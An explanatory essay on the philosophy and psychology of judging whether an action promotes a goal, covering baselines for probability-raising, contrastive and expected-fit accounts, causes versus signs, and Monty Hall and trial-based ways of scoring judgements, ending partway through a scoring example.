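# How reliably people judge whether an action promotes a goal

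## What it is to judge that an action promotes a goal

To judge that an action promotes a goal is to judge that doing it helps bring the goal about. Doctors make such judgements about remedies, governments about policies, and everyone about errands and savings. Philosophers have tried to say what makes these judgements true. Psychologists and statisticians have compared people's judgements with independently measured or computed answers. These comparisons give some idea of how often people are right and in which direction they tend to err.

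Whether an action promotes a goal depends on the circumstances. Opening an umbrella in the rain promotes the goal of staying dry, as the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) observes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Opening it under a canopy does not, because the person would stay dry anyway, and an umbrella full of holes doesn't help in either place. The answer therefore depends on facts about the weather, the shelter and the umbrella that the person may have wrong. It also depends on the goal, since a sound umbrella doesn't help someone who wants to get wet.

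Staying dry is the goal here, and opening the umbrella is the means. In everyday speech the umbrella itself would count as a means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the word for actions, choices and intentions, which may involve tools. Some means cause the goal, as flicking a switch lights a room. Others are part of the goal, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or meet a precondition for it, as registering for a conference does for attending it. Others prevent something that would block the goal, as a vaccination may prevent an illness that would have kept a pupil from finishing the school year.

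Most goals are means to something else. The person with the umbrella may want to stay dry in order to look presentable at an interview, and may want the job for the salary. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* similarly describes final value as the value a thing has as an end, not for the sake of something further. A judge who overlooks the further goal can be right that an action promotes the nearer one but wrong about whether it promotes the one that matters. For example, waiting in a doorway until the rain stops will keep the person dry but may make them late for the interview.

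An action can also promote a goal without achieving it. In an example from Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, someone who wants $100 and acquires a ticket in a fair lottery for $100 has promoted that desire without satisfying it. On a common view, the ticket promotes the desire by raising the probability that it will be satisfied. In symbols, an action A promotes a goal G when P(G given A) > B, where the baseline B is the chance of the goal under whatever the action is compared with. Philosophers disagree about what the comparison should be. If it is with doing nothing, and a person who does nothing has a 0.002 chance of getting the money, then one ticket out of 100 raises the chance to 0.01.

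If promotion is a matter of probability, a single result is weak evidence of whether an action promotes a goal. Buying a ticket promotes the goal of winning even if the ticket loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) notes that smoking causes lung cancer although some smokers never develop it. The same entry also gives an opposite case, in which salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water. Someone who had only ever tried hexed salt would succeed every time and have no way of telling that the hex did nothing.

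### Direction, size and rank

"Does it help?" combines questions about direction, size and rank. Direction is whether the action makes the goal more or less likely, size is how much more likely, and rank is whether the action does better than the other things the person could do instead. The lottery ticket makes the goal more likely by 0.8 percentage points, which sounds more impressive as "five times the chance". A day's paid work would probably help more.

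A sensible person can be right on one of these and wrong on another. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to eat less sodium, and the patient stops using the salt shaker, confident that this takes care of most of the problem. The patient's intake does fall. But contrary to what many people think, over 70% of the sodium in American diets comes from packaged and prepared foods, according to the FDA's *Sodium in Your Diet*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Majority of Sodium in American Diet Comes from Packaged and Restaurant Foods* (2017) reports that in three areas of the country, 71% came from commercial processing, including restaurant meals, and 11% from salt added at the table or in home cooking. For someone with that average diet, giving up all salt at home would remove at most 11% of the total, which is less than cutting the commercial share by a sixth would remove.

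The patient is right that using less salt in cooking reduces sodium, but overestimates the reduction and starts with the wrong means. In China, cooking salt would have been the right place to start. *Dietary Sodium Intake and Food Sources among Chinese Adults*, which draws on survey data from 2010–2012, attributes 69.2% of sodium to salt added during cooking and 6.0% to processed food. The most effective way to reduce sodium can therefore differ from one kitchen to another, even though using less salt in cooking reduces it in either.

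People judging how much an action promotes a goal can also confuse how much it raises the chance of success with how likely it is to be what brings success about. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, describes a case where the two differ. A rogue state has launched a warhead, and an interceptor already on its way has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. The defenders have time for one more measure. They can fire a second interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of hitting if the first one misses, or send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor reaches it.

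The pulse has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead, compared with 0.25 for the second interceptor, which can stop it only if the first has failed. But the overall chance of safety is higher with the second interceptor (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75) than with the pulse (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Bedke concludes that the defenders have most reason to fire the second interceptor, which seems right if they care about stopping the warhead and not about which device stops it.

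At the extreme, an action can be part of the cause and make no difference to whether the goal is achieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve their pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would, in a sense, help to bring about the relief, but the patient would be just as comfortable without it.

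Someone can know whether an action promotes a goal, by how much, and how it ranks against the alternatives, and still not know whether to do it. In another of that entry's examples, a person who ought to take a job in Alaska could get there by flying, but the flight costs more than the job would pay. There may be some reason to fly, but the cost outweighs it. *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* defends an account on which an action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome likelier than some alternative would have. On this account, knowing that an action promotes a goal is an especially weak guide to whether to do it. Elson, who wrote the paper, grants that the account makes "promotion easy and reasons cheap".

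Whether an agent will actually take the action is another separate question, and the answer depends on what the agent knows, what else it wants and what it would have to give up to try. This difference matters for instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The definitions that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects from other writers are about whether such means are useful, while the arguments it then examines are about whether agents will pursue them.

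### Causes and signs

The probability-raising formula can count something as promoting an outcome that it does not influence. For example, when atmospheric pressure falls, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm often follows. Suppose that pressure falls on 20 days in 100, that storms follow on 80% of those days and on 5% of the others, and that the mercury tracks the pressure exactly. The chance of a storm is then 0.8 when the mercury has dropped and 0.05 when it has not, so by the formula, falling mercury promotes storms. These two probabilities also don't show which way any influence runs, because probability-raising is symmetric. If the mercury's drop makes a storm more probable, a storm makes it more probable that the mercury dropped.

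Air pressure drives both the barometer reading and the storms, so once somebody knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing to the forecast. Intervening also shows that the reading doesn't cause storms. If a person sets the mercury by hand on days chosen by coin toss, the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2 wherever the mercury stands, so pushing it down does not help a farmer who needs rain.

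Not every interference shows whether one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer dial to match. The dial reading still correlates with storms, but it doesn't cause them. People who decide for themselves when to take a remedy can face the same problem. If they tend to take it when they are about to recover anyway, recovery will usually follow even if the remedy does nothing.

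An action can also be a mere sign that a goal is more likely to be achieved. Bedke discusses a boxer with a "tell", a small movement he makes every time he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he has just made the movement, but nobody would advise him to make it more often, because it is throwing the punch that raises his chances. Bedke therefore requires that the action itself *make* the goal more probable, which rules out the tell.

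People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he may as well not study, because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He treats the result as fixed, although it depends partly on whether he studies.

That entry sums up its theory by saying that a good decision aims for "the good and not just signs of the good". Some decision theorists disagree, and the standard objection is Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box tend to end up richer, although their choice cannot change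 what is already inside. Some philosophers infer that taking one box is rational, while defenders of the causal theory answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. Both sides can accept that the choice does not put the money in the box and still disagree about which choice is rational. A remedy or a crime policy is meant to change the outcome, so it has to cause a good result rather than merely be a sign of one.

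### Why it matters whether people get this right

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because of what it leads to. Sharadin reports that almost everyone links such reasons to promotion. On this view, a person has an instrumental reason to open an umbrella only if opening it promotes one of their goals. Sharadin and Dellsén point out that Humeans accept this link, and so do many of their opponents when the reasons are instrumental. On one version of Humeanism, all reasons for action trace back to the agent's desires. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, say a little more cautiously that instrumental reasons appear to depend somehow on which actions promote what we desire.

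If that is right, someone who is wrong about whether an action promotes a goal will also be wrong about what they have reason to do, and careful reasoning afterwards will not correct the mistake. For example, someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin can reason consistently and still mix the petrol with tonic, even though, given the facts, they have no reason to drink it.

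Sharadin is concerned with larger decisions. If nearly all capable artificial agents would have reason to acquire resources without limit, Sharadin writes, then maybe nobody should build them, or only governments should, or it is time to build a bunker. But one should not do any of these things on the strength of "intuitive judgments about what promotes what", so Sharadin asks for a principled account of promotion. That is a fair demand, but such an account would establish only what makes a judgement true, not how often people's judgements are true. Definitions of promotion also rely on intuition, since philosophers test them against verdicts in simple cases like the umbrella. Philosophers can stipulate every relevant fact in those cases, which they cannot do when the question is whether a new drug or a sentencing law promotes a goal.

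People judge whether an action promotes a goal in different ways. Some judgements come from trials, as when an umbrella has kept its owner dry last week and the week before. Others are predictions from a mechanism. For example, a person who has never used an umbrella can see that water will run off the cloth. Still others apply a general rule without examining the case. The rule that matters most for all-purpose resources, such as money or energy, which are usable for many different goals, is "more is better". Sharadin finds it intuitive, because surplus energy can always be traded for something else, but argues that it is wrong as a universal claim. Trials, mechanisms and rules can each mislead in different ways. Measuring how badly requires first stating what the action is compared with, then finding an independent answer to score the judgement against.

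A person who is about to say that an action helps should first specify which goal it helps and what that goal is for. They should then settle whether the decision depends only on the direction of the action's effect or also on its size and how the action ranks against the alternatives, because evidence of direction is often no evidence of size or rank. It also helps to imagine that a coin toss, rather than the person, decides on which days the action takes place. If the goal would come about no more often on days with the action than on days without it, the action was only a sign that the goal would come about.

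## Saying what the action is compared with

If an action A promotes a goal G when P(G given A) > B, then whether A promotes G often depends on the choice of the baseline B. Philosophers have proposed several baselines and tested each by looking for a case where it gives an answer that few people would accept. Sharadin works through three baselines using the example of Artie, an ambitious academic.

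### Three baselines

The philosopher Mark Schroeder suggested comparing the action with doing nothing. This works well for the umbrella, because someone who does nothing in the rain gets wet. But suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and the outcome is rigged so that he will get it if he does nothing more and be rejected if he takes any further step, even sending a polite email about the position. Doing nothing is his only way to get the job, yet it doesn't promote his goal on Schroeder's baseline, because doing nothing is compared with itself and so can't raise his chance of getting the job.

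Elson calls this the problem of the "sticky baseline". An action has to improve on the baseline to promote the goal, so staying at the baseline never promotes it. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing, since what one person calls doing nothing, another may call standing firm or being patient. Elson partly defends the baseline. If everything else Artie could do would lower his chances, he has a reason against each of those actions, so he can have most reason to do nothing even though he has no reason *for* it.

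Stephen Finlay proposed comparing the action with not doing it. This time Artie can email the head of the department, the dean or the president of the college. The head or the dean would give him the job, but the president would not. If Artie doesn't email the head, he will email the dean, so he is certain to get the job either way. Under Finlay's proposal, then, emailing the head doesn't promote his goal. Sharadin considers this clearly wrong, since the email guarantees him the job.

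This case is based on one by Behrends and DiPaolo, in which Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B would each satisfy her desire, and button C would not. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. For readers who don't share the intuition that pressing A promotes her desire, Behrends and DiPaolo argue that Debbie has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A, and it is hard to see where that reason comes from if pressing A promotes nothing she wants.

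Comparing an action with Finlay's baseline shows whether the action made any difference, which is worth knowing. Someone who takes one painkiller, but would otherwise have taken another equally good one, has made no difference to their headache. But they would be wrong to conclude that the painkiller doesn't work.

The remaining baseline is the probability of the goal just before the agent acts. Eden Lin defends a version of it, on which an action promotes a goal if it causes the goal's probability to rise. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He could publish regularly, sporadically or not at all. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will adopt these plans are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. His chances of tenure under them are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001. Before he chooses, his overall chance of tenure is

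0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.836 + 0.075 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.911.

Publishing regularly raises Artie's chance of tenure from 0.911 to 0.95, so it promotes his goal. Publishing sporadically lowers it by about 16 percentage points, to 0.75, so it counts as harmful. Sharadin calls this absurd. Publishing sporadically is not the best way to get tenure, but it hardly works against that goal, given how badly Artie would do if he published nothing. Sporadic publishing also counts as harmful on Finlay's baseline, because if Artie does not publish sporadically he will probably publish regularly, and his chance of tenure is then about 0.929.

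Artie's prior chance of tenure is high only because he is conscientious. If he were lazy instead, with the probabilities of regular publication and no publication swapped, his prior chance would be about 0.095. Publishing sporadically would then promote his goal enormously, although the tenure committee would treat his papers the same way. Elson objects to any baseline that depends on what the agent was likely to do. At the extreme, an agent who is certain to take the best action cannot promote the goal by taking it, because the prior already includes the benefit. Lin accepts some of these consequences to keep the view.

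### This action rather than that one

Sharadin and Dellsén respond by giving up the search for a single baseline. They treat promotion as contrastive: an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another action. In the simplest version of their view, doing A rather than C promotes a goal G if G is more probable given A than given C.

Saying what the action is compared with deals with all three of Artie's cases. Doing nothing rather than anything else promotes getting the job at Princeton. Writing to the head of department rather than the president promotes getting the job, but writing to the head rather than the dean does not, since either email would secure it. Publishing sporadically rather than not at all raises the chance of tenure by 0.749, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly lowers it by 0.2. The two claims about publishing seemed to conflict only because "publishing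 sporadically helps" leaves out what Artie would do instead.

The difference between the two probabilities is also a natural measure of how much the action promotes the goal. Sharadin and Dellsén mention that one could use the ratio instead, but don't argue for either.

People do say that an action promotes a goal without saying what the action is compared with. According to Sharadin and Dellsén, such claims are shorthand, and listeners infer the missing alternative from the conversation. They appeal to Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the rule that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. If Artie is wondering whether to write to anyone, a friend can tell him that emailing the dean would help. But if he is choosing between the dean and the head of department, the same remark could mislead him, because it suggests that the dean is the better choice. In ordinary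 conversation, the unstated alternative is usually not doing the action, which may be why Finlay's baseline looked right at first.

Elson resists the contrastive view. It seems clear that Debbie promotes her desire by pressing button A, and it is unsatisfying if the answer depends on which alternative the conversation happens to supply. Elson also argues that the main reason to adopt the contrastive view is that every fixed baseline seems to fail. If one of them works, that reason no longer holds.

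### Elson's raffle

Elson's own proposal starts from a raffle for a bicycle. The organisers will sell all 500 tickets, and Rhys is first in line. If he buys *n* tickets, his chance of winning is *n*/500. Buying 10 tickets surely promotes his goal of winning, and a good baseline should imply that it does.

Using the average of everything Rhys could do as the baseline would avoid relying on what he was likely to do, but it has two problems. He can buy any number of tickets from 0 to 500, so the average chance of winning is 0.5, and buying 10 tickets, with a chance of 0.02, would be far below average and wouldn't count as promoting a win. The average also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose Elson can give a friend £100, £20 or £1 for lottery tickets, and each pound buys the same chance. The average gift is about £40, so giving £20 doesn't count as promoting a win. If five ways of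 handing over £1 in coins count as separate options, the average drops to about £18 and giving £20 does count, even though the choice of coins shouldn't matter.

Elson therefore sets the baseline at the worst the agent could do. Buying even one ticket then promotes winning, because the worst Rhys could do is buy none. The table compares how the accounts treat Artie's three cases, assuming that writing to nobody in the second case would lose him the job and that doing nothing in the third means publishing nothing.

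| What the action has to beat | Doing nothing when the fix is in | Writing to the head of department | Publishing sporadically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Does not promote | Promotes | Promotes |
| Not doing the action | Promotes | Does not promote | Does not promote |
| The probability just before acting | Promotes, unless he was certain to do nothing | Does not promote, if he was certain to write to the head or the dean | Does not promote |
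| A stated alternative (Sharadin and Dellsén) | Promotes, rather than anything else | Promotes rather than writing to the president, but not rather than writing to the dean | Promotes rather than publishing nothing, but not rather than publishing regularly |
| The worst available action (Elson) | Promotes | Promotes | Promotes |

Elson's account depends on what agents can do, not on what they are inclined to do. If button C is in a locked glass case, Debbie will get what she wants whichever available button she presses, so Elson concludes that pressing A does not promote her desire.

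The drawback of such a low baseline is that nearly every action promotes some goal. Elson imagines having $10,000 and wanting $20,000 in ten years. The chance of success is 0.7 after investing the money, 0.3 after putting it in a savings account, 0.1 after doing nothing, 0.05 after giving half to charity and 0.01 after giving it all away. By this standard, giving half away promotes the goal of doubling the money, because giving it all away is worse.

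That sounds wrong, and Elson admits that it might provoke an incredulous stare. Elson replies that someone who gave away half could at least say something in their defence, and that the reason matters when the person also has a second goal. If the donor badly wants to be on a college's list of contributors, and either gift would get them on it, the chance of doubling the money is a good reason to give half rather than all. Elson thinks people rarely mention such reasons because it would usually be pointless or misleading.

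On Elson's account, an action promotes a goal if it serves the goal better than at least one unspecified alternative. That makes "promotes" a poor guide for someone choosing what to do. A financial adviser could correctly tell a client that giving half the money away promotes doubling it, even though this would be bad advice.

### Goals that cannot be achieved

All the accounts so far require an action to make the goal more probable than something else would. They imply that nobody can promote a goal that is certain to fail. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, argues that people can. Someone who wants to live forever but has no chance of doing so seems to have a reason to take a pill that adds a thousand years to their life. Another example is the goal of achieving nothing. Its probability is always zero, because anyone who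 achieved it would have achieved something. But a person with that goal seems to get closer to it by frustrating some of their other goals.

Sharadin's explanation is that an action can promote a goal by making the world fit it better. If Julie wants six bars of chocolate and has three, getting a fourth improves the fit, even if she has no hope of getting six. But some actions promote a goal without improving the fit. Filling a car with petrol promotes the goal of getting to the State Fair, even though a full tank in the driveway is no more like being at the fair than an empty one. Sharadin therefore proposed that an action promotes a goal if it improves the fit or raises the probability of achieving the goal.

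This either/or account goes wrong when the two come apart. In an example from Sharadin and Dellsén, Annie wants 100 chocolate bars, has 49, and could swap them all for a one-in-100 chance of winning 100. The swap raises her probability of getting 100 bars from 0 to 0.01, so it would promote her goal, although it will almost certainly leave her with no chocolate. Sharadin and Dellsén's solution is *expected fit*. They score each possible outcome from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

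EF(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × fit(outcome).

Doing A rather than C promotes the goal if A has the higher expected fit. If fit rises in proportion to the number of bars, keeping the 49 bars scores 0.49 and swapping them scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so Annie should keep her chocolate. Even without exact proportionality, the result holds as long as having 49 bars fits her goal more than a hundredth as well as having 100.

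Not everyone agrees that people can promote impossible goals. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, point out that someone who wants to live forever probably also wants to live another thousand years, which the pill would certainly promote. They recommend "checking the neighbourhood" for an achievable goal before concluding that the action promotes the impossible one. When they imagine a person who has only the impossible goal, they no longer find it obvious that the person has a reason to act.

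Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, accepts the advice but not the conclusion. A person with the impossible desire that none of their desires be satisfied may also have the achievable desire that fewer of them be satisfied, but it makes sense for them to have the achievable desire partly *because* of the impossible one. If all reasons depend on promotion, having the achievable desire must promote the impossible one, and the problem returns. Elson suggests that both desires might come from something else, such as a religious conviction that satisfying desires is bad.

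Elson also looks for cases with no achievable goal nearby. Suppose Elson is in Montreal and wants to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has only enough fuel left to reach Saskatchewan. Driving there would bring the world closer to the one Elson wants, but it seems pointless. Someone who longs to visit another star has no reason to take the lift to the top floor just to be slightly nearer to it. These examples are persuasive, at least for goals where only complete success is worth anything. A goal like Julie's is different, because four bars of chocolate are worth having even if she never gets six. So it helps to know whether partial success is worth anything before judging whether an action promotes a goal.

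### Which probability

A baseline alone doesn't determine whether an action promotes a goal, because "probability" can mean different things. Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, call the question of which meaning to use the Interpretation Question. They consider three answers and find each unsatisfactory: objective chance, the agent's degree of belief, and how strongly the evidence supports the outcome.

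Whether an action counts as promoting a goal can depend on which kind of probability is used. Suppose the organisers of a raffle with 500 tickets have already drawn the winning number, 37, and locked it in a safe. Rhys is considering buying ticket 52, which he believes is lucky. Buying it doesn't raise his objective chance of winning, which is zero either way. On the evidence available to anyone outside the organisers' office, buying it raises the probability from 0 to 0.002. By Rhys's own estimate, it might raise the probability to 0.5.

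Each interpretation also has its own problems. If the laws of nature and the past fix everything that happens, and every chance is therefore either 0 or 1, then no action raises a chance from one intermediate value to another. Behrends and DiPaolo infer that in that case no action could promote a goal by raising its chance. Some philosophers, including Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer, reply that chances can be intermediate even in such a world.

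Having very little evidence creates a different difficulty. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, but those probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who knows nothing about a new drug could put the probability that it helps at one half, by listing "helps" and "doesn't help", or at one third, by listing "helps", "does nothing" and "harms".

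Sharadin and Dellsén see no need to choose between chance and belief. Their account can use objective chances to determine what in fact promotes a goal, or an agent's own probabilities to determine what promotes it according to that agent. But the choice matters a great deal when measuring how reliable people are. If Rhys's own belief determines whether the ticket promotes his goal, he can hardly be wrong, so there is very little accuracy to measure. If objective chance determines it, he is wrong because the draw was already over, which he had no way of discovering. Judging him by the evidence separates that bad luck from the mistake he could have avoided, believing in lucky tickets.

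### Intuitions as evidence

Almost every argument in this debate depends on intuitions about what promotes what. Philosophers reject the prior-probability baseline because it seems absurd that publishing sporadically harms Artie's chances, and they reject Schroeder's because doing nothing seems to be exactly what Artie should do. If they choose an account because it agrees with these intuitions, it isn't independent evidence that the intuitions are right. Sharadin distrusts intuitions about whether gathering resources promotes a goal, but relies on intuitions about promotion to choose between accounts of it. That may be reasonable for cases as small as Artie's, but it assumes that intuitions about small cases are trustworthy.

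Philosophers can still catch some mistakes this way, though only by comparing intuitions with other intuitions. They can use DiPaolo and Behrends's advice to identify intuitions that are really about a different goal, and Elson's example of a drive to Saskatchewan to test the idea of fit on a case that its supporters did not design.

Intuitions agree well in plain cases. Neither side doubts that buying more raffle tickets gives Rhys a better chance than buying fewer, or that Debbie does better to press A than C. Intuitions differ when the goal is certain or impossible, or when it is unclear what would happen otherwise. Behrends and DiPaolo describe Julie, who presses a button that satisfies her desire, not knowing that a man would have satisfied it if she hadn't. They think she promotes her desire, but they acknowledge that not everyone shares the intuition behind cases of this kind. Elson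 considers a man who will die before the end of the century whatever anyone does, and finds it "wholly obvious" that shooting him today does not promote his being dead by then. Elson expects some readers to disagree, and calls the disagreement a clash of intuitions.

The sharpest disagreement concerns a person whose only relevant goal is to have none of their desires satisfied. They can choose between two pills, the stronger of which frustrates one more desire than the other. Sharadin and Dellsén find it "bewildering" to say that the person has no more reason to take the stronger pill, while Elson finds it "wholly natural". All three have thought about promotion for years and agree on every fact in the example, so more information about the pills would not settle the disagreement.

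Neither the disagreement in the disputed cases nor the agreement in the plain ones shows how well people judge whether remedies or policies work. The disputed cases are artificial, and the opinions about them come from a handful of philosophers, not a survey. In the plain cases, once the chances of tenure are stipulated to be 0.95 and 0.75, people only have to see which number is larger.

The disputes suggest that people can misjudge whether an action promotes a goal even when they have the facts right. Two people can agree on all of Artie's probabilities and still disagree about whether publishing sporadically helps, because one is comparing it with publishing regularly and the other with publishing nothing. Comparing two stated actions avoids this problem, even for those who reject the contrastive account. Elson thinks that Debbie promotes her desire even without a comparison, but also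 ranks actions by how probable they make the goal, and says that this ranking settles what there is most reason to do when only one goal is at stake. Elson and the contrastivists therefore agree on how the options compare in all of Artie's cases, and disagree only about when "promotes" applies without a comparison.

Someone claiming that an action promotes a goal should therefore write the claim as "this rather than that". The alternative should be something the person might actually do. If there are several alternatives, each needs its own comparison, since an action can do better than one and worse than another. It also helps to state what would happen if the person didn't act, and whose information the probabilities are based on. For example, "More police patrols will reduce burglaries" might become "on last year's figures, spending the money on patrols rather than street lighting will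 reduce burglaries". The second claim is harder to defend, but the council needs to know whether it is true if it can afford only one of the two.

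## Checking a judgement against the truth

Once a claim names both actions, as in "patrols rather than street lighting", researchers can compare it with the ground truth, an answer that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. They find that answer by calculating it, by building a laboratory task in which they set the chances themselves, or by running a randomised trial.

### Calculating the answer

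In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of the American television game show *Let's Make a Deal*, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open one of the other doors to reveal a goat, and must let the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. If both of the other doors hide goats, he tosses a coin to decide which to open. Does switching rather than staying promote the goal of winning the car?

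Switching doors doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. If the contestant picked door 1 and the car is there, switching loses. If the car is behind door 2 or door 3, the host has to open the other of those two, so switching wins. The three positions are equally likely, so switching wins two times in three.

When a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, the car is behind door 2 two times in three. Most people feel that the chances must be even, because two doors are left. If contestants pick door 1 in 600 games, the car will be behind each door in about 200 of them. When it is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 in only about 100 games, because he opens door 2 in the rest. When it is behind door 2, he opens door 3 in all 200. So he opens door 3 in about 300 games, and the car is behind door 2 in about 200 of those.

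*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reports that between 79% and 87% of people in different cultures stay with their first door. Even with practice, people often fail to switch. *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, by Herbranson and Schroeder, describes a 1995 study by Granberg and Brown in which people played 50 rounds. The players gradually switched more, but levelled off at about half the time. Herbranson and Schroeder had six students play 200 rounds on a touch screen, without any story about doors or goats. The students switched on 57% of the first 50 rounds and 66% of the last 50, a rise that could be chance. Six pigeons playing for grain went from switching on 36% of rounds on the first day to 96% on the thirtieth, though they had far more practice, with up to 100 rounds a day.

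A later experiment, reported in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (James, Friedman and colleagues, 2018), found even less improvement. Players learned the result after every round. Those who began with the standard game switched 39% of the time in their first ten rounds. They then played ten rounds of a different version, and when they returned to the standard game they switched 38% of the time. None of the repeated-play studies that Saenen and colleagues reviewed found people switching on every round. A player who switches at random two-thirds of the time wins only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the games, or 56%, compared with 67% for a player who always switches.

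Players' choices can also improve while their beliefs stay wrong. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, conclude from earlier experiments that practice makes people switch more but doesn't help them reason correctly about the probabilities. A player who switches while believing the chances are even has chosen the better action but is wrong about how much better it is. A player who stays may think staying is better, or may think it makes no difference and prefer the door they already have. Researchers who record only choices can't tell which of these beliefs a player holds.

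James and colleagues also tried offering both of the other doors together, so that a player who switched would win if the car was behind either. Switching wins as often as in the standard game, but players switched about 80–90% of the time. This suggests that players in the standard game stay with their first door more because they have trouble working out what the host's action reveals than because they are attached to it.

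The answer of two-thirds depends on the host's rules. For a contestant who has picked door 1 and seen a goat behind door 3, a formula from Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, simplifies to

P(switching wins) = b / (a + b),

where *a* is the chance that the host opens door 3 if the car is behind door 1, and *b* is the chance that he opens it if the car is behind door 2. Under the rules above, *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 1, which gives 2/3. If the host doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat, *a* and *b* are both 1/2, and switching wins half the time. If he offers a switch only to contestants who have already found the car, *b* is 0 and switching always loses.

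Mueser and Granberg point out that published versions of the problem left these rules out until the early 1990s. They also show that staying is the best response to a host who is trying to keep the car. Some people who gave the "wrong" answer may therefore have correctly answered a different problem. This can't explain every wrong answer, because people often stay even when they know the rules and see the results. Still, a calculated answer is certain only if its assumptions are true. A contestant on a real show couldn't calculate how the host behaves and would have to find out some other way.

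### Setting the chances in a laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can control which action promotes the goal. Herbranson and Schroeder programmed a second version of their game that looked the same on screen but placed the prize after the player's first choice, so that staying was now the better choice and won two-thirds of the time. Six other students switched on 30% of the first 50 rounds and 28% of the last 50. They usually made the better choice, but staying every time would have won more often.

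The ground truth in such a task is the contingency, which is the chance of the outcome with the action minus its chance without it. For switching, the contingency is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the standard game and −1/3 in the reversed one. Researchers know these figures exactly because they wrote the program, and they can change them to see whether people's judgements change accordingly.

However, players see only a sample of rounds. Suppose someone tries switching three times and staying three times in the standard game. There is about a 32% chance that staying will win at least as often as switching. A player who then concludes that switching doesn't help is wrong, but may have read the evidence correctly. So it is worth comparing a player's judgement with the results they saw as well as with the programmed chances.

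A laboratory task also can't show how well people judge real remedies or policies. Outside the laboratory, people may know something about how an action works, and they rarely get 200 rounds with immediate results. Herbranson and Schroeder call their reversed game "highly non-natural", because food in the wild doesn't move in response to where an animal first looks.

### Measuring the effect in a trial

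A randomised trial is usually the best available standard for a real remedy or policy. Researchers randomly assign people, schools or villages to receive the intervention or not, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is an estimate of the treatment effect.

That estimate compares the intervention only with what the other group received, such as a placebo. It is also an average. If an intervention raises half of the pupils' scores by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 6, its average effect is a gain of 2 points, even though no pupil's score rose by 2.

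The effect may also differ elsewhere, so a judge who correctly reports what a trial found in one country can be badly wrong about another. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary on it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used an older collection of development studies to predict each paper's result from other papers on the same intervention and outcome. Half of the predictions missed by less than 0.093 SD, but the average miss was 0.170 SD, which is larger than the average effect in that collection (0.12 SD).

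### Scoring a judge

Suppose a school official predicts how much each of five interventions would raise attendance compared with changing nothing. Researchers then run a trial of each. The figures in this invented example are percentage points.

| Intervention | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free bus passes | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Home visits | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Free breakfasts | 10 | 6 | 4 |
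| Text reminders | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Prizes for attendance | 4 | −1 | 5 |

The simplest score is the share of directions a person got right. The official said all five would help, and four did, so the score is 0.8.

For rank, a common score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and measured orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

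where *n* is the number of interventions and *d* is the difference between an intervention's predicted and measured rank. The official put everything in the right place except home visits and breakfasts, which should have swapped. That gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

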